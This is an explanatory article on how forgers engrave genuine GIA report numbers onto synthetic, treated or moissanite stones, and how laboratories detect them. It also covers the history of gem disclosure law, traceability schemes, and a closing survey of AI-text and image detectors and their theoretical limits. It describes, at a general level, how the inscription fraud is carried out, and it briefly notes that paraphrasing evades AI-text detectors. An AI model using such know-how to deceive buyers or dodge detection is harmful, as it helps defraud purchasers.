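GIA can engrave a diamond's report number on its girdle with a laser, and a jeweller who doesn't screen stones can still read the number. Anyone can enter it in GIA's *Report Check*, an online look-up that shows the data GIA has on file and, for some reports, a copy of the report and a diagram of the stone.

Report Check confirms that a report is genuine, but not that the stone in the buyer's hand is the one GIA graded. A buyer who has read the number through a lens and found a matching record will easily assume that it is, so in practice the number came to stand for the diamond's identity. People who forge report numbers give a stone another diamond's history, rather than hiding its own as people did when they polished off the GE POL inscription.

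To counterfeit an inscription, a forger picks a genuine report for a natural, untreated diamond, finds or cuts a synthetic or treated stone that nearly matches that diamond, and engraves the report number on the stone's girdle. The online record gives the forger the measurements to aim for.

A police case in Surat, India's main diamond-cutting city, shows how little equipment the fraud needs. National Jeweler's *Investigation Into Fraudulent GIA Reports Continues in India* (2021) describes how police detained a diamond trader that August and seized 24 GIA reports, five diamonds inscribed with the numbers of better stones, and the laser machine they believed had made the inscriptions. Business associates had reportedly given the trader genuine reports without the diamonds. Other reports were fakes that used genuine numbers. GIA's Indian laboratory found that most of the stones paired with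 reports for natural, untreated diamonds were synthetic or treated.

### Stones cut to match a report

In 2017 a client sent GIA's laboratory in Carlsbad, California, a 1.76-carat round stone for an updated report. The stone was inscribed with the report number of a natural diamond GIA had graded two years earlier, but the font was not GIA's. Breeding and Ardon (2017), in *Synthetic Diamond Fraudulently Inscribed To Match Natural Diamond Report*, compared the stone with GIA's record of the original. The original weighed 1.74 carats, was two grades better in both colour and clarity, and was type Ia. The new stone contained boron and had the growth pattern of an HPHT synthetic.

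A shop could have caught this one by weighing it, since diamonds do not get heavier. Breeding and Ardon believe their client had noticed inconsistencies and sent in the stone for that reason.

Later copies resembled the original diamonds more closely. The table compares four stones with the diamonds whose numbers they carried. IF (internally flawless) is the best clarity grade shown, followed by VVS1, VVS2 and VS1.

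| When GIA received or announced it | Diamond in the report | Stone with its number | What the stone was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.74 ct, D, VVS1, type Ia | 1.76 ct, F, VS1, type IIb | HPHT synthetic |
| February 2021 | 1.50362 ct, E, VVS2, type I | 1.51212 ct, D, VVS2, type IIa | Synthetic |
| May 2021 | 3.078 ct, G, IF, type Ia | 3.075 ct, H, VVS2, type IIa | CVD synthetic, heat-treated under pressure |
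| June 2021 | 1.502 ct, D, IF, type Ia | 1.497 ct, E, IF, type IIa | HPHT-treated natural diamond |

The February stone was one of several that clients had sent to GIA laboratories around the world. Branstrator (2021) reported in *More Stones with Fraudulent Inscriptions Submitted to GIA* that its colour was a grade better than the grading report stated, but its cut was only "very good" where the original's was "excellent". It was also about a hundredth of a carat too heavy, a difference that a shop could easily blame on a badly set scale.

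The stone announced in May was harder to catch. GIA's *Procedures detect counterfeit inscriptions* (2021) lists the stone as 9.39 to 9.41 mm across and 5.76 mm deep, compared with 9.33 to 9.38 mm and 5.74 mm for the natural diamond. The weights differed by 0.6 milligrams. Few shops would reject a stone over differences this small, or over a single colour grade. GIA's Antwerp laboratory saw under a microscope that the inscription was false. Spectra then showed the wrong diamond type and a strong silicon-vacancy signal, and DiamondView showed the layers of interrupted CVD growth.

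Barrie and Teuthof, of the Antwerp laboratory, found faint traces of an older GIA number on the girdle of the June stone. They used it to trace the stone to 2013, when GIA had examined it and recorded a second inscription, "BELLATAIRE", the later brand name of General Electric's treated diamonds. Someone had polished off both inscriptions, leaving even fainter traces of the brand name than of the number, and added the number of an untreated diamond graded in 2010. A jeweller would have seen a flawless, nearly colourless stone of almost exactly the same size as that diamond. The treatment showed up only in photoluminescence.

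Other laboratories found similar stones. In September 2021, the Belgian laboratory HRD Antwerp received a 1.50-carat diamond whose weight, cut and clarity grade matched the GIA report whose number was inscribed on it, according to National Jeweler's *Another Diamond With Fake GIA Inscription Surfaces* (2021). HRD examines every type IIa stone closely and found that this one had been HPHT-treated. Its inclusions were "quite similar" to those in the report but not identical, which proved that the number belonged to another stone. A jeweller who compared the stone with the report under a microscope might have seen the difference, but would have needed more time than a normal sale allows.

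The International Gemological Institute (IGI) had an easier case with a 6.01-carat pear-shaped stone that a client submitted in Tel Aviv. Diamond World's *IGI Uncovers Fraudulent 6.01ct Lab Grown Diamond with Natural Inscription* reports that its weight, outline and main qualities closely matched the online data for the natural diamond whose number it carried. The depth was wrong, though. National Jeweler's *IGI Detects 6-Carat Lab-Grown Diamond With Fake Inscription* adds that the graders saw a carbon inclusion where the report's diagram marked a feather (a small crack), and a cloudy inclusion that ruled out the reported VVS1 grade. A shop with a gauge and a microscope could have found all of this, but not the spectral line at 737 nm that identified the stone as CVD. The Italian laboratory Gem-Tech had just reported three more CVD stones with the numbers of natural diamonds, each accompanied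 by a printed report.

In 2025 GIA described four stones examined at its Dubai laboratory, two CVD synthetics and two HPHT-treated natural diamonds. The forger had matched the reports closely, but the inscriptions had inconsistent fonts and the numbers were in the wrong places on the girdle. The laboratory identified the two treated diamonds with Fisher and Spits's 575/637 nm test. With a microscope, a jeweller who knew GIA's lettering might have questioned the inscriptions but could not have detected the treatment.

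### Moissanite with a diamond's number

Some forgers inscribed diamond simulants instead of diamonds. *Synthetic Moissanite with Fraudulent GIA Inscription* (Hlatshwayo and Eaton-Magaña, 2020) describes a 1.02-carat moissanite, submitted in Johannesburg, that carried the number of a natural diamond of the same weight. It was the first simulant on which GIA had found a fraudulent inscription, and GIA received two more before the note went to press.

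Moissanite is less dense than diamond (3.22 times the density of water, against 3.52), so a forger cannot match both a diamond's weight and its size. At equal weight, a moissanite has about 9% more volume. If the proportions are the same, it is about 3% larger in every dimension. A one-carat round stone would be roughly 0.2 mm wider, which an ordinary gauge would show.

Moissanite also splits light into two rays, so the back facets look doubled under magnification. But a shop that relied on a thermal probe could have accepted the stone as diamond, because some probes register moissanite as diamond. A later example, at 1.71 carats, matched its report in weight and cutting style. Odake (2022) reports that GIA's Mumbai laboratory noticed the wrong font on that stone too.

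### Why measurements are harder to copy than a number

A laser can engrave any number on a diamond, and nothing physical ties that number to the crystal. People who forge AI watermarks exploit a similar lack of connection between a mark and the content that carries it. A diamond's measurements are physical properties of the stone, so a forger who wants to match them has to find or cut a suitable one, and each additional property on record narrows the choice.

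Polishing can only remove material, so an honest owner's stone may be slightly smaller than recorded, for instance after a repair, but not larger. The stones of 2017 and February 2021 were heavier than the weights on their reports. The stone announced in May 2021 was slightly lighter than the original but wider and deeper, which repolishing cannot explain either.

The June 2021 stone came much closer to passing this test. It was lighter than the original and 0.06 mm shallower, as a repolished stone would be, and its smallest diameter was only 0.01 mm too large. Its diamond type showed that it was a different stone, because polishing cannot turn a type Ia diamond into a type IIa one.

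GIA published the types of both the stone and the diamond in the copied report for eight forgeries, the four in the table and the four from Dubai. In every case the report belonged to a type I diamond and the stone was type II, so the mismatch revealed the forgery. This is mostly chance, because type Ia diamonds are much more common and a forger who ignores type will nearly always pair a type II stone with a type Ia report. A screener that looks for clustered nitrogen would have referred all eight stones for further testing, including those a jeweller could not have caught with a scale and a lens.

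A better-informed forger could avoid the mismatch by choosing the report of a natural type IIa diamond. Report Check includes a letter on diamond type for some stones, which could help the forger find one. A nitrogen-based screener would still refer the stone for further testing, and the laboratory could still examine its growth pattern and photoluminescence.

Inclusions are hard to copy because a forger cannot place them at will. HRD called them the diamond's fingerprint. But they can't help identify a flawless diamond, and the reports copied in May and June 2021 were both for flawless diamonds. Forgers can also search for a synthetic with roughly the right inclusions, and they now have a very large number to search through. GIA (2024) estimated that India alone produced up to a million carats of CVD diamond a month.

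### Crossing out false numbers and checking stones

When GIA finds a false number, it engraves Xs or other characters over it to make it unreadable. It then issues a new report and inscribes the new number, with "Laboratory-Grown" or "Treated Color" where that applies. Depending on the case, it may also inform the client, the police or the public. An owner could polish all this off, as someone did with the Bellataire inscription, but GIA would still have the stone's true measurements and spectra on file. In the 2021 case, HRD instead declined to issue a report and returned the diamond to the company that had sent it, because it grades HPHT-treated stones only if the client discloses the treatment.

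After IGI and Gem-Tech published their cases, GIA announced on 9 January 2024 a same-day service to check whether a diamond matched its report. The service opened in New York the next day and was free for a limited period. GIA (2024) expected to need 15 minutes for one loose diamond, an hour for two to five, and a day for more than five. The service accepted mounted stones, which take longer, and diamonds with no inscription, since the laboratory compares the stone with the file. National Jeweler's *GIA's Same-Day Service Now Available Everywhere* reports that the other GIA laboratories soon offered it too. IGI started a similar service for members of a New York dealers' association, according to National Jeweler's *GIA, IGI Introduce Same-Day Service Amid Reports of Fraud*.

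GIA's service takes fifteen minutes, so a dealer near a laboratory can have an expensive stone checked before paying. A couple buying a ring would find this harder, because they would need a client agreement with GIA.

GIA also sells a $695 viewer for shops called Match iD, which it announced in 2022. The viewer photographs the inscription, and software compares the picture with the one GIA took when it engraved the stone. A forger therefore has to reproduce the lettering and its exact position as well as the number. GIA's Patel told Jeweller Magazine that the software would recognise a counterfeit even on a diamond cut to the same specifications as the original, but GIA has published no error rates.

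One case does support it. In November 2026 IDEX Online's *Pink 6ct Lab Grown Etched to Resemble Natural Rough* described a natural diamond of 1.80776 carats that carried the number of a 1.80058-carat one. Match iD detected errors in the font, position and alignment. Because the stone was natural, a screener for synthetics could have correctly passed it. The two weights differed by 1.4 milligrams, too little for most shop scales to detect.

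GIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* limit Match iD to loose natural diamonds, mostly those with full grading reports from late February 2022 onwards, though it covers all stones with the shorter Diamond Dossier report. It also fails if someone has bleached or reground the girdle. Older diamonds that it doesn't cover, and diamonds already set in rings, have to go to the laboratory.

All these checks depend on GIA's own file being right. In October 2015 GIA invalidated 1,042 reports because an outsider had gained remote access to its grading database and altered the results before GIA printed them. Comparing one of those diamonds with its report would have confirmed a false grade. GIA asked for the stones back, but National Jeweler reported about a month later that only 175 had been returned.

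Nobody has published a count of forged inscriptions. Breeding and Ardon wrote in 2017 that GIA rarely saw such blatant fraud. By 2021 Barrie and Teuthof called it common in the marketplace, though GIA said it had no evidence that the recent cases were connected. The National Pawnbrokers Association's notice for a GIA webinar, *How to Match a Diamond to its GIA Report* (2024), suggested that the cases might involve a very small number of the millions of reports GIA issues each year. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a few hundred forgeries would give every laboratory regular cases and still be a tiny share of those reports.

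### Synthetics shaped like rough diamonds

A rough diamond has no facets and usually no grading report, so buyers judge it partly by its shape and surface. Forgers imitated the octahedral shape of natural diamond crystals in moissanite before they tried it in diamond. GIA described a 9.71-carat example in 2017, without evidence that anyone meant to deceive. In 2022 it described a 7.42-carat one that someone had carved with stepped edges to look like a crystal partly dissolved by magma.

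In 2026 a CVD diamond appeared in the same disguise. It was a nearly colourless crystal of 6.87 carats, and the De Beers scientists who examined it knew of no earlier case. IDEX Online's *GIA Impostor Alert* says the stone was submitted to GIA. Rapaport's *De Beers Analyzes Lab-Grown Stone Imitating Rough Natural Diamond* also credited GIA originally, but a correction of 2 September says that De Beers scientists did the work. The confusion probably arose because the four scientists who wrote up the stone, all of whom work for De Beers, published their article in GIA's journal, *Gems & Gemology*.

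Raman spectroscopy showed that the crystal was diamond, not moissanite, but did not determine its origin. The first problem was its shape, because it had only one pair of parallel faces and a true octahedron has four. The faces were also extremely flat and had polishing lines, whereas a natural crystal has growth steps and small triangular pits.

In a natural octahedron, all eight faces are parallel to the crystal's octahedral planes of atoms. X-ray diffraction showed that none of this stone's faces were. Two opposite faces were instead parallel to cube planes, as they would be if someone had cut the shape from a CVD block, which normally grows outwards from a cube face.

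The infrared spectrum was type IIa. That alone proves little, but it was suspicious in a well-formed octahedron, because natural octahedra like this are almost always type Ia and natural type IIa diamonds are usually irregular lumps. DiamondView imaging then established that the stone was grown by CVD. It showed orange bands from stop-and-start growth, crossed by threads of blue light.

The De Beers scientists could think of no motive except deceit. Carving a CVD block into an octahedron wastes material, so a cutter would get a much smaller gem from the octahedron than from the block. Jeffay (2026), in *The Rough Impostor*, guesses that a genuine crystal of this kind would have sold for $20,000 to $40,000, and argues that the fraud almost certainly depended on the stone never reaching a laboratory. The victim would probably be a cutter, who might learn the truth only after sending the finished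 gem for grading. A successful fake could also enter at the first step of a scheme that traces diamonds from the mine.

Judging a crystal by its "heft", or how heavy it feels for its size, would not protect buyers, because synthetic and natural diamond have the same density. Screening would work much better. The De Beers team tried a wide range of existing instruments on the stone, and they correctly referred it for further testing. If such fakes became more common, instrument makers could adapt their screeners for rough diamonds.

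The team also thought a forger might be able to reproduce some natural surface features by etching, but that the details would be extremely difficult to get right on faces cut at the wrong angle to the crystal.

Later that year GIA described a 6.06-carat pink CVD diamond whose maker had apparently tried to disguise it as natural rough. The stone was shaped like an octahedron and then probably etched to look partly dissolved. GIA called it the most sophisticated disguise of this kind it had documented in a CVD diamond. The maker or a later owner had turned the stone pink with HPHT treatment, irradiation and further heating. According to IDEX Online, GIA identified it from silicon-vacancy lines and from growth layers seen in DiamondView, both of which lay too deep for etching to change. GIA did not say who had submitted the stone, and gave no sign that anyone had offered it for sale as natural.

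De Beers's scientists wrote in the spring that there was no evidence that synthetic diamonds were being widely substituted for natural ones in the rough supply, and one more stone hardly changes that. Jeffay thinks large numbers of such fakes are unlikely, but accepts that a few may have got past buyers who didn't have their stones tested.

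## Disclosure rules, traceability and prices, 1957 to 2026

Many buyers don't have their diamonds tested. Disclosure rules require the seller to tell buyers what they are buying, and the seller may know something about the stone that no laboratory could find out.

In 1929 the jewellery trade agreed the first comprehensive American rules with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The rules restricted words such as "diamond", "synthetic" and "genuine", but did not require sellers to disclose treatments. European jewellers went a little further in 1933, when the federation that later became CIBJO told its members to disclose dyes. *Gem Treatment Disclosure and U.S. Law* (Overton, 2004) describes a distinction that appeared soon afterwards between "trade accepted" treatments and those that sellers had to disclose. Dealers could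 lobby over which treatments counted as accepted, and the distinction complicated the subject into the 1990s.

### Coated diamonds and the New York law

In 1957 the FTC issued new guidance that included Rule 36, on coloured stones. Anyone selling a diamond that had been coloured by coating, irradiation, heating or any other means was supposed to disclose this, and to say so if the colour was not permanent. Sellers widely ignored the rule, and at least one company openly offered to coat diamonds for New York dealers.

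In 1962 New York State made it a crime to sell a coated diamond without disclosing the coating. According to Overton and Shigley, the law forced the practice out of the mainstream market, although GIA still occasionally sees a coated stone. Crowningshield reported in 1965 that GIA had helped the authorities prosecute a jeweller for selling painted diamonds. The 2014 text of *Sale of artificially colored diamonds*, in New York's General Business Law, covers irradiation and heating as well as coating. It requires written disclosure and makes a knowing violation a misdemeanour.

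Rule 36 also covered irradiated stones, but it achieved very little there. GIA's journal wrote in 1974 that the colour of most heated or irradiated gems could not be distinguished from untreated colour, and that sellers customarily called such gems "natural". Five years later JCK reported that the trade had "consistently ignored" the rule. The criminal penalty surely helped against coatings, but it probably also helped that a gemologist with a microscope could usually prove that a diamond was coated.

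### Laser drilling

Treaters began drilling diamonds commercially in 1969 to remove dark inclusions, but American rules did not require sellers to disclose the drilling until 2001. The trade caused much of the delay. In 1978 the FTC announced that it would retire many of its industry guides, and the Jewelers Vigilance Committee offered to rewrite the one for jewellery. Its first proposal required disclosure of drilling. Manufacturers and dealers objected that checking melee, or small diamonds, was impractical, so the committee dropped the requirement in 1979. In 1981 it restored the requirement for stones of 0.20 carats or more.

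The 1981 draft also excused sellers from disclosing any treatment that nobody could detect, even if the seller knew about it. This would have limited the law to what laboratories could already find. The FTC left that exemption out when it issued new Guides in 1996, but it required disclosure only of treatments that were not permanent or that called for special care. Sellers therefore did not have to disclose laser drilling, because a drill hole is permanent. The agency also thought the small opening a laser leaves was much like the natural blemishes on most diamonds.

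Three years later the 1996 wording became important for General Electric's whitened diamonds. JCK reported at the time that Lazare Kaplan's lawyers had studied existing law and decided the company didn't have to disclose the process. Their reading was at least arguable, because the colour change was permanent and the stones needed no special care. But the Guides named heating as an example of a treatment to disclose, and most people in the trade thought sellers would have to disclose a heat treatment.

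The Federal Trade Commission reversed its position on drilling because of evidence on prices. Its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals and Pewter Industries* (2000) cites a trade petition that put the price difference between a diamond with a black inclusion and one with the inclusion drilled out at up to 25%. Drilling might raise a stone's clarity grade from SI1 to VS2, making it worth more than before but less than an undrilled VS2, so a buyer who wasn't told would overpay. All but one of the comments on drilling favoured disclosure. From 10 April 2001 sellers were to disclose any treatment with a significant effect on a stone's value.

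Trade groups had asked for an exception for sellers who did not know about a treatment and could not reasonably have known. They were worried mainly about General Electric's process. The FTC described it as undetectable in its December 2000 notice, citing the company's own comment, but Fisher and Spits had already published their photoluminescence test that spring. The FTC refused the exception because it thought dishonest sellers would use it as an excuse, and it said that everyone in the trade had a duty to make reasonable inquiries about what they bought. Honest retailers would have to trust the agency not to pursue them for someone else's deception.

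The main thing the rules added to the instruments was that a seller who knows a stone has been treated has to say so, even if no laboratory could detect the treatment. But a seller who keeps quiet about an undetectable treatment is very hard to catch.

### The current Guides and who enforces them

The FTC last revised the Guides in 2018, and that version was still in force in July 2026. National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018, updated September 2026) dates the next scheduled review to 2028.

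The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) require sellers to describe a synthetic diamond as "laboratory-grown", "laboratory-created" or "[manufacturer name]-created", or to use another phrase that makes clear it was not mined. Sellers may not call it "real", "genuine", "natural" or "precious". The guides keep the 2001 rule on treatments. These requirements apply at every level of the trade, from manufacturer to shop.

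The Guides explain how the FTC interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. They are not legally binding, so the agency must prove in each case that the seller broke Section 5 itself. Overton still advised jewellers in 2004 to treat them as law, because courts give the agency's judgement great weight.

The FTC normally begins by informally asking the seller to agree to stop. If that fails, it can take the case to an administrative judge, who can order the seller to stop, or in serious cases go straight to a federal court. In 2004 the maximum penalty was $11,000 per violation. Competitors and consumers can also sue. Some states, including Florida and Massachusetts, direct their courts to follow the FTC's interpretations. In New York, a seller who complied with the Guides has a complete defence against a charge of deceptive trade practices. Competitors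 and others may also complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising claims, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *National Advertising Division Weighs in on Advertising Claims Related to Lab-Grown Diamonds*.

These laws differ on whether a seller's ignorance matters. New York's criminal statute applies only to someone who knowingly sells a treated stone, and a buyer suing for fraud by nondisclosure must also show that the seller knew. The Guides have no such condition. A jeweller who never tests anything is therefore better protected against a criminal charge or a fraud suit than against the FTC. That is an odd incentive when so many shops don't screen their stones. Overton warns, though, that a jeweller who didn't know may have trouble proving it.

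### Few cases, and mostly for theft

Formal enforcement of the Guides has been rare. By late 2003, Overton could find only one published federal case that interpreted them, a private dispute involving the Home Shopping Network. Jewellers may have been obeying the rules, the FTC may have been enforcing them only occasionally, or offenders may have settled quickly to avoid publicity. Overton thought the last explanation was the most likely, but this is hard to check because many complaints are handled confidentially.

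In the spring of 2019, the FTC sent warning letters to eight companies whose advertisements for synthetics or simulants might have been deceptive (Graff, 2019, *A Quick Review of the FTC's Rules on Lab-Grown Diamonds*). The agency could find the evidence in those public advertisements, but it has no advertisement to examine when a dealer slips a synthetic into a parcel of mined stones.

The clearest recent prosecution over hidden synthetics was for theft. In July 2024 a grand jury indicted a Manhattan dealer for replacing other merchants' natural diamonds with synthetics. Fortune's *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers of $460,000* (2024) reports that he allegedly made two of the swaps while pretending to weigh stones worth $185,000 and $75,000, and that the substitutes had forged GIA inscriptions. He pleaded guilty to second-degree grand larceny on 27 February 2025.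 The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2025) said he was expected to receive five years' probation. He had already paid $200,000 in restitution, and a third diamond, worth $200,000, had gone back to its owner.

This was a light penalty for a man with his record. He had pleaded guilty to wire-fraud conspiracy in 2018, in a case where a dozen men were accused of cheating wholesalers out of more than $9 million, and was sentenced to 366 days in prison (Graff, *NYC Diamond Dealer Accused of Lab-Grown Diamond Swaps*). The restitution in the later case was also $60,000 less than the value prosecutors had put on the two diamonds he swapped at the scales.

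An Oregon jeweller received a far heavier sentence, 20 years, for stealing from and defrauding customers between 2018 and 2022. Selling synthetics as natural was only one of the accusations, so the sentence doesn't show the usual penalty for failing to disclose a synthetic. National Jeweler's *Oregon Jeweler Sentenced to 20 Years for Stealing From, Defrauding Customers* also mentions schemes involving watches and cash, and an estimate that restitution would exceed $500,000.

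Diamond exchanges can punish their members, and expulsion might hurt more than a fine if a dealer depends on access to a trading floor. When glass-filled diamonds reached the market in the late 1980s, a few exchanges banned them, and many others threatened to expel any member who sold one without disclosing the filling. Overton and Shigley report the threats but no expulsions.

### The dispute over the word "synthetic"

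In 2009 a European standards agreement accepted "laboratory-grown diamond" and "laboratory-created diamond" as synonyms for "synthetic diamond". The ISO standard later included the same terms, and CIBJO adopted them in 2010. On 7 September 2026, at its centenary congress in Italy, CIBJO reversed that decision and backed "synthetic".

CIBJO's Diamond Commission argued that HPHT and CVD stones are made by an industrial process and do not grow in a laboratory, as IDEX Online's *CIBJO Backs 'Synthetic' Terminology for Lab Growns* reports. The World Federation of Diamond Bourses passed a resolution in favour of "synthetic". So did the London Diamond Bourse, which called it the most technically accurate of the three terms and the best understood internationally. The London bourse also wanted a description that didn't rely on marketing language, according to IDEX Online's *London Diamond Bourse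 Favors Synthetic Terminology*.

The Diamond Producers Council, which represents the synthetic diamond industry, rejected the recommendation as "biased and deceptive" (Dybis, 2026). The strongest support for its objection comes from the FTC, which dropped "synthetic" from its list of recommended terms in 2018 because the word was likely to confuse consumers, who might take it to mean an imitation such as cubic zirconia. The FTC did not prohibit the word, but it said that sellers would be deceiving people if they used it to imply that a competitor's synthetic diamond was not an actual diamond.

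In the same revision the FTC removed "natural" from its definition of a diamond, reasoning that synthetics have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined stones. Ernest Blom, who then led the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, complained of "too much of a bias" in the new Guides. Synthetic-diamond companies welcomed the changes, and Rapaport noted that they had long complained that the ISO definition served only the natural-diamond industry.

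Both sides have a point. A factory with thousands of reactors is not much like a laboratory, and "synthetic" suggests "fake" to some shoppers. Each side also prefers the word that helps its sales.

Governments differ on what to call lab-grown diamonds. Russia now requires "synthetic", as Belgium and France do, according to *Russia Requires Lab-Growns Be Called "Synthetics"* (Bates, 2026). National Jeweler's *GJEPC Says Indian Trade Will Use FTC-Approved Terminology for Lab-Grown Diamonds* reports that India's gem export council said its members would follow the American terms, although the country's consumer protection authority has set up a group to review them. JCK's *After CIBJO, "Synthetic" Battle Moves to FTC* suggests that the next dispute is over the American Guides.

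The choice of term matters to a shopper comparing two honestly labelled rings, but it doesn't affect the detection of undisclosed synthetics, because a dishonest seller will use neither term.

### Tracing a diamond from the mine

Disclosure rules rely on a seller to admit that a stone is synthetic or treated. Tracing schemes try to document that a stone is natural by starting a record at the mine and adding to it each time the stone changes hands. The best known is Tracr, which De Beers built on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. De Beers launched Tracr at full scale in May 2022 and said it had registered a quarter of its production by value at its first three sales of that year. That figure covered only one company's output and excluded the large stock of diamonds that people already owned.

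A ledger protects what somebody entered, but it cannot show that the entry describes the stone being examined. Someone could introduce a disguised synthetic, like the octahedra of 2026, before the first entry or at the cutting stage. Cutting removes much of the crystal's weight and all of its original shape, so the measurements taken at the mine no longer identify the stone.

A detailed scan of the rough crystal makes it harder to substitute another stone during polishing, because the polished gem has to fit inside the original outline, any remaining inclusions should be in the right places, and the diamond type should match. After polishing, a dishonest owner can still present the record with a different diamond, as with a grading report.

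### What falling prices do to the incentive to cheat

In 2020, De Beers charged a flat $800 a carat for the synthetic diamonds it sold under its Lightbox brand, according to National Jeweler's *To Sell or Not to Sell, That's the Lab-Grown Question*. Prices have since fallen. National Jeweler reported that De Beers announced in May 2025 that it would close Lightbox. In March 2026, the moissanite maker Charles & Colvard filed for bankruptcy, citing cheaper synthetics among other pressures. CIBJO's committee on synthetic diamonds told the 2026 congress that falling retail prices for synthetics were also putting pressure on the prices of natural diamonds.

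The Manhattan case gives a rough idea of the price gap for large stones. At Lightbox's 2020 rate, even a ten-carat synthetic would have cost $8,000, if the brand had sold one. The cheapest natural diamond in the case was worth $75,000.

This price gap is much larger than the ones earlier treaters could exploit. Laser drilling changed a stone's price by up to 25%, and a dealer who hid General Electric's treatment in 1999 might have doubled their money. The table shows what a seller could gain by passing off a one-carat synthetic as natural. Only the $800 is a real price, and the others are illustrative assumptions.

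| Natural stone sells for | Synthetic costs | Gain from hiding the origin | Gain as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 25% |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | 150% |
| $5,000 | $800 | $4,200 | 525% |
| $5,000 | $200 | $4,800 | 2,400% |
| $3,000 | $200 | $2,800 | 1,400% |

The gain per stone cannot exceed the natural price. Once synthetics are cheap, a further fall in their price adds little to the gain, and a fall in natural prices reduces it. Cheaper synthetics still make failed attempts cost less, so a forger who needs a close match for a particular grading report can buy several candidates and discard most of them. A larger gain per stone also makes screening worth more to buyers. At the prices in the third row, a shop that caught two such stones would save $8,400, more than the $5,500 price of a DiamondProof.

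Low prices have also created a large market for diamonds sold openly as synthetic. The CIBJO committee said that more than half of the engagement rings sold in the United States, by volume, now have synthetic diamonds. National Jeweler reported in November 2026 that one producer, Kira Jewels, had expanded to 10,000 CVD reactors and could make 750,000 polished carats a month. A grower with that many willing customers has no need to deceive anyone, and a shopper who wants a cheap diamond can buy one that is labelled correctly, but anyone who later resells the stone can leave out the label.

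It is hard to tell which effect is larger. The steep fall that Printer described in parcels containing undisclosed synthetics suggests that the honest market had the larger effect, at least for small stones. But automatic screening spread over the same period and may explain much of the fall. Expensive single stones are different, because a cheat can make tens of thousands of dollars by swapping one stone and fooling one buyer.

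## Classifiers for AI-made text and images, 2019 to 2026

A diamond screener can pass most mined stones because growers cannot cheaply reproduce clustered nitrogen. AI-made content has no known trace of how it was made that is as hard to imitate. Classifiers rely on many small statistical differences between model and human output, and these can change with each new model.

### Training on labelled examples

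A text classifier is usually a language model itself. Training adjusts it until its scores match the "human" and "AI" labels on example texts as closely as possible, so nobody has to specify which features of the writing matter. OpenAI built a detector this way in 2019 for text from its GPT-2 model. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers have to retrain such a detector for each new language model.

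In January 2023 OpenAI released a broader classifier, trained on text from 34 models. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) report in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. They had tested the classifier at a threshold where it flagged 1% of human-written texts, and it caught 30% of the passages GPT-3.5 had written as continuations of Wikipedia articles. GPTZero, a commercial detector from about the same time, caught 7%.

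GPTZero has improved a great deal since then. It and its competitor Pangram are both trained classifiers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that Pangram's developers pair human samples with very similar texts written by a model. This makes it harder for the program to score well just by learning which subjects are common in AI-made text.

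### Measuring how predictable a text is

Other detectors need no labelled examples. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, then picking one, usually one of the more likely ones. A detector can run a finished text through a language model to find the probability of each token. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-perplexity, which is low if the text is predictable. People tend to write less predictably than models, so a low value suggests that AI wrote the text.

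Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, improved on this by comparing a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. Their program replaces about 15% of the words, does this 100 times, and calculates the following under the suspected model:

log *p*(passage) − average log *p*(altered versions)

A model's own writing tends to be near a local peak of its probabilities, so almost any change makes the passage less likely. Changes to a person's writing can make it more or less likely, so the average change in probability is closer to zero. On news articles written by the model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DetectGPT was designed to use probabilities from the model that wrote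 the text, which ChatGPT did not make available.

Predictability also depends on what the user asked for. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI-written paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The user had requested this unlikely combination, but a detector without the prompt could count it as evidence of a human author.

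Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two similar language models:

score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the text are according to the other model. An odd subject raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity, so their ratio stays low if the wording is otherwise typical of a model. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI-made. Across news, creative writing and student essays, the method detected more than 90% of texts from the ChatGPT of the time and misclassified one in 10,000 human texts as AI-made.

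Trained commercial classifiers have since overtaken Binoculars. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven detectors by a combined accuracy score. Pangram scored 0.982, GPTZero 0.909, and Binoculars below 0.897.

### Traces in images and video

Many image generators enlarge a small internal version of the picture, which can leave patterns among neighbouring pixels that a camera would not produce.

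The detector that Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *AIGI-26* combines several such traces. One part filters out most of the picture's content to leave its fine texture, compares the colour channels, and measures what is lost when it shrinks the image to half size and enlarges it again. Another part splits the image into coarse and fine wave patterns and measures their strength in different directions. A small neural network then learns which combinations of these measurements separate generated images from photographs.

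A video classifier can apply similar tests to single frames and can also look for unnatural changes from one frame to the next.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the performance of any detector working from the text alone has a limit, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a model's text belongs to the set and the chance that a person's text does. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

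A detector in effect picks out one such collection, the texts it flags. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Applying this at every possible threshold gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The same reasoning limits the share of AI texts a detector can catch if it is allowed to flag at most 1% of human texts.

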